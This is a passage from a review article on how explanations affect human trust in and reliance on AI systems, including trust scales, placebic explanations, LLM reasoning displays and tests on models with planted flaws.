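Some researchers count any rise in trust as a success, but explanations do not always produce one. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. Of these, they list 31 that measured trust, by questionnaire or by how often people agreed with the model, and they describe the effects of explanations as mixed. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a trustworthy system less when given full explanations than when given none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex.

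*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038). If both quantities follow bell curves, a person whose system is more explainable than average has about a 56% chance of above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

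Results also varied between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their estimates imply that the true correlation lies between about zero and a little under 0.4 in most studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

Atf and Lewis also don't make clear what kind of evidence went into the average. They say they excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics, but they also say that 60 of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Both statements can be true if all 30 also reported suitable statistics, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how an interview study produced a correlation.

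Atf and Lewis did not separate good models from bad ones, which is a larger problem for using their result as evidence about trustworthiness. If an explanation exposed a biased loan model and people trusted the model less, the explanation would have worked, but it would have lowered the average correlation. The correlation may also come partly from people who rated both explainability and trust highly because they liked the system.

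### What trust scales measure

Many researchers write their own trust questions or ask only one, which makes results hard to compare. Others adapt an established scale, most often one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this scale on 1,485 people. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said, for example, that the sky was brown. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

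| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Average distrust | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

Ratings on the scale therefore vary strongly with trustworthiness when failures are obvious. The videos included no explanations or hidden faults, so the study doesn't show that ratings would also fall if a loan model used race without users knowing.

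Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated in their data (about −0.95). The correlation in the newer study was weaker (−0.70), and some of it came from combining ratings of good and bad AI. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of roughly −0.46 among people who watched the same video. A statistical model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust also fitted the answers better than a model with one dimension, although neither fitted well by one common measure.

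This matters because many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items into a single score. Suppose one person averages 5 on both the trust and distrust items because a chatbot writes good poems but invents references. Another averages 3 on trust and 2.2 on distrust because they know little about the chatbot. Both get a combined score of 4.17. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate trust and distrust scores, which would distinguish these people.

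They acknowledge that the second dimension may come from the wording of the items. All the distrust items are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can make one attitude look like two. A scale with positively and negatively worded items for both trust and distrust would help settle the question. In the meantime, reporting two scores is sensible because researchers can combine them later.

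### Why ratings and behaviour differ

Trust and reliance differ in scope as well as in cause. Raees and Papangelis point out that trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance involves a decision about each case. Two officers might both rate their trust in a model 5 out of 7, even though one accepts mainly its correct advice and the other accepts its advice at random.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that collects both kinds of data. Participants see eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earn $0.25 for each answer they judge correctly. They also rate statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs." An ideal participant would judge all eight answers correctly and presumably give the system a mediocre rating, so a method that raised the average rating might well be doing harm.

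*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ratings with behaviour. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's original answer.

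| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice in a real situation (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How often it said incorrect things (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Adopted its answer to the fifth question | 95% | 80% | 61% |

Students gave a low rating of 2.5 to the model that had always been wrong, yet 61% of them adopted its next answer. Part of the reason is that they had felt unsure about this fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of all students would have switched by chance. The ratings put the three groups in the same order as the behaviour, but they would have been a poor guide to how many people would follow the model.

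The wording of the questionnaire also mattered. One model was right half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. Students were almost as willing to follow it as the model that had always been right (3.9 and 4.1), but they reported that it made many more errors. Asking people to estimate a model's error rate may therefore reveal more about whether their trust is warranted than asking how much they trust it, and researchers can also check the estimate against the real rate.

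### Explanations that contain no information

If people's ratings respond to the content of an explanation, an empty explanation should not raise them. Psychologists call such an explanation *placebic*. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% when told "because I have to make copies".

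In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) compared three versions of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, which the app still recommended for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and saw a certainty level for each recommendation.

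| Number of people out of 10 who: | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Felt they understood how the algorithm worked | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The rise from two people to nine is hard to attribute to chance, even in groups this small. The two kinds of explanation differed by only one person on each trust question, and more people felt they understood the algorithm after reading the empty text than after reading the informative one. Eiband and colleagues had built a mock-up with prepared recommendations and no algorithm, so even the "informative" explanations described calculations that never took place.

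The salad result is weaker evidence for a placebo effect. One of the empty explanations was that people would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason given is empty, but the explanation also included the promise of a better result, and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

Later experiments suggest that empty explanations don't always work. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security payments, then tested them without help. During practice, some people saw useful explanations, for example that people with long lifespans should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Others saw empty explanations or none.

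People who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors on the test than people who had seen empty ones (2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05), but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI that gave the explanations. So satisfaction ratings would not have shown which explanations were useful. But people who saw empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice than people who saw none, which counts against Shymanski and colleagues' earlier argument that almost any explanation will beat no explanation. These results are about satisfaction, and trust might behave differently.

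Bad explanations can also lower people's trust in a system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that fewer people followed an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs when given plausible but unfaithful explanations than when given none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In both experiments, as in the tweet study with random highlights, explanations changed how people responded to a system whose accuracy stayed the same.

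Eiband and colleagues recommend that experimenters include an empty explanation as a baseline. Suppose average trust is 3.0 with no explanation, 3.7 with an empty one and 3.8 with the method under test. The usual comparison, against no explanation, shows a gain of 0.8, but the content of the method's explanations accounts for only 0.1 of it. This baseline doesn't show whether the gain is warranted, because informative text can also raise trust in a bad model.

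### A loan study with a good and a bad model

To separate warranted from unwarranted trust, experimenters have to vary the model as well as the explanation, as in the three-step test. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, did this with a simulated loan-approval task. Each participant worked with a good model that was about 90% accurate and a bad one that was about 65% accurate because 40% of its training labels were random. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation and rated their trust:

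| Explanation | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| List of important features | 3.51 |
| Detailed, with context | 3.87 |
| Interactive, so that people could ask questions | 4.22 |

The design is right, but these averages combine the two models. An average of 4.22 could mean 4.80 for the good model and 3.64 for the bad one, and interactive explanations might then have helped people tell them apart. It could also mean that people trusted both models equally, at 4.22. Sunny does not report the separate averages, so we can't tell how much of the added trust was warranted. The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues reported trust for each classifier separately, and explanations did not widen the gap in trust between them.

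Sunny's study had only 15 participants, or about four for each kind of explanation. The paper states that this was enough to detect medium-sized effects, but comparing four groups reliably would take well over a hundred people. It also reports statistically significant differences between explanations, but the published figures don't seem to support this if each person contributes one average score (F is about 2.6, and significance would require about 3.6). Treating each person's ratings of the two models as if they came from different people would give a significant result but exaggerate the evidence.

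The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the number of loan applications participants saw per model (5 or 15) and the top of the trust scale (5 or 7). If participants saw only five applications, a model that is 65% accurate had a 43% chance of making at most one mistake. Many participants would then have had little chance to notice that this model was worse, even if they had known every correct answer.

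Sunny mentions that participants were more accepting of the bad model when they could understand its reasoning or challenge it through interaction, and interprets this as a sign that people value fairness and a transparent process as well as accuracy. But if the contract was to judge loans correctly, this greater acceptance could equally be a sign of unwarranted trust.

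## Experiments in which explanations caused overtrust

Overtrust is trust that exceeds a model's trustworthiness. Many experiments on overtrust have no group that judges the same model without the explanation, so they can show that people overtrusted a model that came with explanations, but not that the explanations caused the overtrust.

### Data scientists with interpretability tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists from a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant had one of two popular tools. One was SHAP, the attribution library. The other fits a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can inspect every curve.

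The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at 38. The researchers then asked the 11 participants directly about each affected feature and gave credit for any hint of confusion or suspicion. Four participants noticed something odd about age, three noticed that education appeared twice in different forms, three questioned the arbitrary categories for working hours, and one noticed that a single type of employer had three names. That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44, or 25%.

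Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants did better on two broader questions that did not require finding a fault in a chart. Ten doubted that a model from 1994 would work today, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

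Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the tools' real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The scrambled charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but made no significant difference to how ready they thought it was for deployment. Few people in any group voiced suspicions. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above neutral. One who had seen scrambled charts wrote that the influence of education, marriage and white race on income "makes actual sense".

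Neither study included participants who worked without a tool, so we can't tell whether the tools made data scientists more trusting. Some participants also based their ratings on other evidence, such as the model's performance figures, and both models were about 90% accurate. It is still troubling that survey participants' willingness to deploy the model hardly depended on whether its explanations made sense, although more experienced data scientists were more sceptical.

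### Clinicians with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues included the comparison that Kaur and colleagues lacked, in an experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the US short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They judged two cases on their own, three with a normal model's predictions and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

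On their own, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the normal model raised it. Explanations reduced that harm by 2.3 points, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations failed to prevent over-reliance, but there is no sign that they caused it. They may have helped a little, though at the most favourable end of that range the biased model would still have lowered accuracy by about four points. The failure to prevent over-reliance matters because recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the damage from a model's errors. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI,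 despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the failure to the difficulty of interpreting the explanations. Comparing clinicians trained to read the explanations with untrained ones would test this claim.

A smaller experiment with neurosurgeons also found little benefit from image explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 surgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction.

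### Language models that justify their answers

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and they can give fluent reasons for wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how these explanations affect people. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer attributed to an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so they could control whether each one was right, included a paragraph of explanation, or included links to three sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

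The first two rows of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last row, calculated from the other two, shows how often people were right overall, given that Theta was right half the time.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
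| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

In the first column, people followed Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people would have guessed.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on right answers by 11.0 percentage points and on wrong answers by 4.6. The explanations therefore caused some overreliance, but at these rates they would still improve people's accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time (0.110a > 0.046(1 − a) when a > 0.295, where a is the AI's accuracy). The results don't show that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers do not report a significant difference between the two increases, and people rated the quality of the justification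 almost identically whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

Sources, by contrast, increased reliance on right answers by 6.2 percentage points and reduced reliance on wrong ones by 10.0. Adding an explanation to the sources raised reliance on wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of that reduction. People were most accurate with sources alone, even though 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. People were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked a link, compared with 49.2% when they had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click.

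Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed 69.7% of the self-contradicting answers and 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations, so an explanation can help people catch a mistake. But even when the explanation contradicted the answer, people followed it almost as often as they followed wrong answers with no explanation (73%). The three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways, since the researchers didn't choose where the contradictions occurred.

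### Revealing a model's reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning they wrote before answering. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of a law school admission test, with a chatbot to help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

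| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |

Only the first two groups can be compared fairly, because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, a small to moderate effect, but did not change how many problems people solved. GPT-5 was right on five of the ten problems, so the summaries increased trust in a model that was wrong half the time. The summaries may not account for all of the increase, because only the people who saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness after every problem.

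The third group did worst, but it used GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but people could ask the chatbot anything, and GPT-OSS-20B may have given poorer replies. The experiment therefore can't show that reading the full reasoning made people worse at the problems.

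*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people would still defer to an AI when they knew more than it did. In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw the same education and experience ratings as the AI. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the right decision than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. People decided on each candidate before and after seeing the AI's advice, and they earned $0.075 for every correct decision.

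| Final decisions that matched the AI's advice | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and people had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| People also knew the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

People sensibly followed the AI less when they had information it lacked. But those who saw its reasoning followed it about four percentage points more often than those who didn't, although the reasoning could not have accounted for the rating the AI was missing. The effect was small, but it occurred even though people had money at stake and had already made their own decision.

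Chen, Gao and Liang also report that the personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points among those who saw extensive reasoning. They conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. Some of the difference could instead arise because people who saw reasoning started from a higher level and had less room to improve. In the first half, when the AI was better at the task than people were, seeing its reasoning had modestly improved their accuracy.

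### Reasoning with planted errors

People who read a model's reasoning critically should trust the model less when the reasoning is bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a moral scenario (a picture and a short text) with a model's verdict and reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. The researchers had edited the rest to leave out an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

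| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Self-contradicting | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Contradictions and invented details lowered readers' trust by about a point, and most readers noticed them. Missing steps were much harder to notice, perhaps because nothing on the page looks wrong. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in the ordinary reasoning of six models.

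Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error trusted the system nearly as much (3.12) as people who saw sound reasoning (3.23), while those who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99). This suggests that noticing the error lowers trust, although people who are suspicious of AI may also be quicker to report errors. Participants probably detected errors more often than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers asked all of them whether there was an error. Everyone saw some reasoning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether showing it raised trust.

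Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might". Trust barely changed (2.70 and 2.56). They interpret this to mean that confident language suppresses scrutiny. But error reports averaged about 46% across the tones, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning, so they apparently include reports of errors in sound reasoning. A confident tone may just make people less willing to report errors, whether or not the reasoning contains any.

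*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity to tone in a smaller experiment. Its 68 participants read answers to six factual questions, each with a sound or a flawed rationale. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

| | Trust in the information (1–5) | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rationale | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed rationale | 3.81 | 86% |
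| Expressed certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| Expressed doubt | 3.75 | 84% |

One sentence about certainty therefore made at least as much difference as whether the reasoning was sound. However, these figures don't demonstrate over-reliance, because the answers were apparently correct. For example, when asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the model answered no even when its rationale placed Miami in California, so people were right to accept the answer. As in the experiment by Park and colleagues, no group saw the answers without a rationale.

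### Why explanations might raise trust

Several psychological accounts could explain these results, and they imply different remedies. Researchers have tested these accounts much less thoroughly than the effects themselves.

People may mistake the ease of reading a fluent explanation for understanding the problem. Fernandes and colleagues looked for this in their data on how far people overestimated their own scores. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of the effect of seeing reasoning came through trust in the AI and how much through enjoyment, meaning how interesting and exciting people found the chatbot. Only the effect through enjoyment was statistically significant.

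That is weak evidence that a pleasant impression inflates people's self-assessment. Enjoyment isn't the same as ease of reading, and the researchers didn't vary how easy the text was to read. The estimated effect was also tiny, about 0.13 problems out of ten. A better test would present the same reasons in an easy-to-read version and a difficult one.

People tend to think they understand how something works, such as a zip, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who reads an explanation of a loan model might similarly believe they understand the model and never find out otherwise.

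The data scientists seem to fit this description, since they were confident about the charts but few survey participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. So do the people in Hong and Roth's experiment, who became much more confident about predicting GPT-4 but hardly any better at it. But overconfidence has many possible causes. The illusion differs from the others in that confidence should fall when people try to explain what they think they understand, and neither experiment tested this. A researcher could test it by asking people to rate their understanding of a model, write down how it would decide several cases, and then rate their understanding again.

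**A sign of competence.** People may also assume that a system able to give reasons must be good at its job. This would explain why empty explanations raised trust in the nutrition app, and why brief reasoning persuaded the hiring managers about as well as extensive reasoning. Similarly, some of the data scientists trusted their tools because of the tools' reputation, and one said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

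In the most direct test, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026, *Unveiling the hidden layer*) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had manipulated to be right half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations. People who found the AI more transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. People who held either belief more strongly tended to abandon right answers for wrong advice more often. After the researchers controlled for these beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned right answers less often. In standardized units, the harmful association through the two beliefs was 0.43 and the helpful direct one was −0.26, which leaves a net harmful association of 0.17.

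These figures make the competence account look better established than it is. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and seeing them had a correlation of just 0.105 with abandoning right answers and 0.097 with believing that the AI was competent. In a sample of 200, correlations that small could easily be chance. The other links are between what people did during the task and opinions they gave in a survey afterward, so a general enthusiasm for AI could produce much the same pattern.

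**A feeling of clarity.** The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use a feeling of clarity, the sense that everything fits together, as a signal to stop inquiring. Nobody has time to investigate everything, and this feeling is often a good sign that we have thought about a question enough. But if something produces the feeling without real understanding, people stop too early and have no reason to go back and find the mistake.

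Nguyen's philosophical argument implies that explanations should reduce people's desire to look further, including when the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues' data fit this prediction well. For wrong answers without sources, the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one. For right answers, the share fell from 71.4% to 28.2%.

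Part of this drop is reasonable, because an explanation answers the most obvious follow-up question, "why?" The researchers also recorded only what people said they would do, and they didn't measure a feeling of clarity. Clicking on sources is a better measure of inquiry because it is real behaviour. It fell much less than the stated intention to ask questions, from 27.9% without an explanation to 22.1% with one for wrong answers, and the overall effect of explanations on clicking was not statistically significant.

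### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. For example, people can check a route drawn through a maze by following it, which is much quicker than solving the maze. Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Many explanations don't do this. A list of influential words may accurately show why a classifier called a hotel review fake, but it doesn't give the reader a way to confirm that the review is fake.

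A simple calculation shows why the same explanation could help or harm. Suppose a person thinks that advice has a chance p of being wrong, that a wrong decision would cost them L, and that checking would reveal an error with probability d. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where c is the cost of checking. If a loan officer thinks the model is wrong 10% of the time, a bad loan costs $1,000 and a check catches half of all errors, checking is worth $50 per application. If it takes $60 of the officer's time, the officer will skip it.

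Suppose an explanation reduces the cost of checking to $20. Checking becomes worthwhile, so over-reliance should fall. But if the explanation is also so convincing that the officer's estimate of p drops to 3%, checking is worth only $15 and the officer will still skip it. A convincing explanation that doesn't make checking cheaper can only discourage checks. People don't do this arithmetic for every decision, but it separates an explanation's effect on the cost of checking from its effect on the estimate of p, which most experiments measure together.

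Another approach is to make people think before they can defer to the AI, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer before they see its advice. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's weights did no harm when people had first estimated the prices themselves.

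The hiring experiment shows a limit of this remedy. All participants decided first, yet those who saw the AI's reasoning still followed its advice more than those who didn't. The experiment had no group that saw the advice before deciding, so its results don't contradict those of Buçinca and colleagues. Deciding first may have made everyone less reliant on the AI without cancelling the extra influence of its reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues hoped that hiding the answer behind a button would also encourage independent thought, but people in that group read the model's reasoning before they had to commit to an answer, so they could still adopt its conclusion.

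Most of the findings make sense if explanations reduce over-reliance only when three conditions hold. The explanation must contain something the reader can check against their own knowledge or an outside source. Checking it must take less effort than doing the task without help. Wrong answers must also fail the check more often than right ones do.

Theta's population figures met all of these conditions for anyone who divided 213 by 430, and sources met them for people who clicked the links. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations helped even when the model was wrong, may have met them too. When an explanation omits a step, the reader has nothing to check. A heat map over an X-ray may show which parts of the image a model relied on, but a clinician has to know how to interpret the map and still has to make the diagnosis.

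The last condition is likely to become harder to meet as language models get better at writing. If a model can justify a wrong answer as well as a right one, even careful readers won't be able to tell them apart by reading the justification. A claim whose errors are hard to hide, such as a figure the reader can look up, would help.

These conditions apply when the contract is that the model will be correct. With other contracts, a reader may check everything in an explanation and still miss the problem. The law students in the bail study could have confirmed every detail of a defendant's previous jail terms without learning that the classifier used race.

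### From online workers to auditors

Almost all the participants in the language-model experiments were online workers. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer and paid a flat fee of $3.75. An auditor reviewing a bank's loan model knows the subject, has more time and may face consequences for missing a fault. Auditors are also looking for problems, while the participants mostly wanted an answer. In the calculation above, p, d and L should all be higher for an auditor, who therefore has more reason to check. The share of wrong answers that online workers accept is thus a poor estimate of the share that auditors would accept.

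But the studies of professionals give little reason to assume that expertise prevents overtrust. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which machine learning practitioners, as well as lay users, misused interpretability tools and trusted them too much. The 11 data scientists came closest to doing an audit, since they had to examine a model and answer direct questions about the faulty features. They still missed three quarters of the planted faults. However, the group was small, and most of them did not know the dataset well. An auditor who knew the bank's customers might have been more surprised by a sudden jump in income at age 38.

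Chen, Gao and Liang suggest that specialists may rely on an AI less because they are confident in their own knowledge, or more if its reasoning uses the authoritative jargon of their field. Their experiment tested neither possibility.

Auditors' greatest advantage is that they can test the model as well as read its explanations. A clinician in Jabbour's experiment had to accept or reject a prediction based on what was on the screen. An auditor with access to a loan model can change an applicant's race, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. An explanation that suggests which features to change could help with this, even if it would mislead someone who simply believed it.

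Auditors may also do better if they know what kind of fault to look for. Park and colleagues tested this only on language models, which they asked to find the planted errors in the moral reasoning. The models caught 31% of missing steps when asked generally about errors and 79% when given descriptions of the possible types of error. In both cases, they wrongly reported errors in 20% of sound reasoning. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. If people respond similarly, a checklist that describes the likely faults could help auditors notice what an explanation leaves out, but asking them to look for one specific fault might lead them to report many that aren't there.

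## Tests on models with known flaws

If an auditor reads explanations of a loan model and finds nothing wrong, either the model is sound or the explanations failed to expose the flaw. Researchers can estimate how often explanations fail in this way by running a known-flaw test. They build or choose a model with a defect, give investigators an explanation method, and count how often the investigators find the defect. Other investigators examine the same model without the method, and some examine sound models as a control. The results give two rates:

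- The hit rate is the share of flawed models that investigators flag as flawed.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that investigators flag as flawed.

The gap between the rates is a rough measure of how well investigators can tell flawed models from sound ones. Suppose they examine 20 biased loan models and 20 sound ones, with these results:

| | Biased models flagged | Sound models flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gap |
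|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 8 | 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Method A | 16 | 3 | 80% | 15% | 65 points |
| Method B | 16 | 14 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Method A helps, while method B mostly makes people suspicious of every model. An experimenter who tested only biased models would rate the two methods equally.

Planting a flaw in a model is a form of the three-step test of trust, since the experimenter changes the model and checks whether people's judgement of it also changes. Randomizing a network's weights changes the model too, but a planted flaw can be much closer to the faults auditors worry about.

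### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in front of snow and no husky was. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

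"Why Should I Trust You?" showed ten predictions from a husky-wolf classifier to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

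| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

If we count every student who withheld trust as a hit, the hit rate rose from 63% to 89% after they saw the explanations. The explanations also seem to have worked for the right reason, since 13 more students named the actual flaw. But the test didn't include a sound classifier, so we don't know the false-alarm rate. No students looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and a second look alone might have led some of them to notice the snow. The flaw was also easy to find, because snow is visible and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues to it.

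Another experiment in the paper did include a better model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell Christian texts from atheist ones. One had learned to use irrelevant details such as email headers. It scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on new websites. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Online workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were good at choosing the one that would do better in the real world, even though it had lower test accuracy. Being suspicious of models in general would not have helped them, because they had to pick one. However, an auditor rarely has a better version of the same model to compare it with.

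### Cues that nobody mentioned

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs with a classifier's predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. Depending on the heat-map method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. The reasons participants gave show that they rejected the second classifier mostly because it named the wrong breeds, so the difference in ratings is weak evidence that the heat maps helped.

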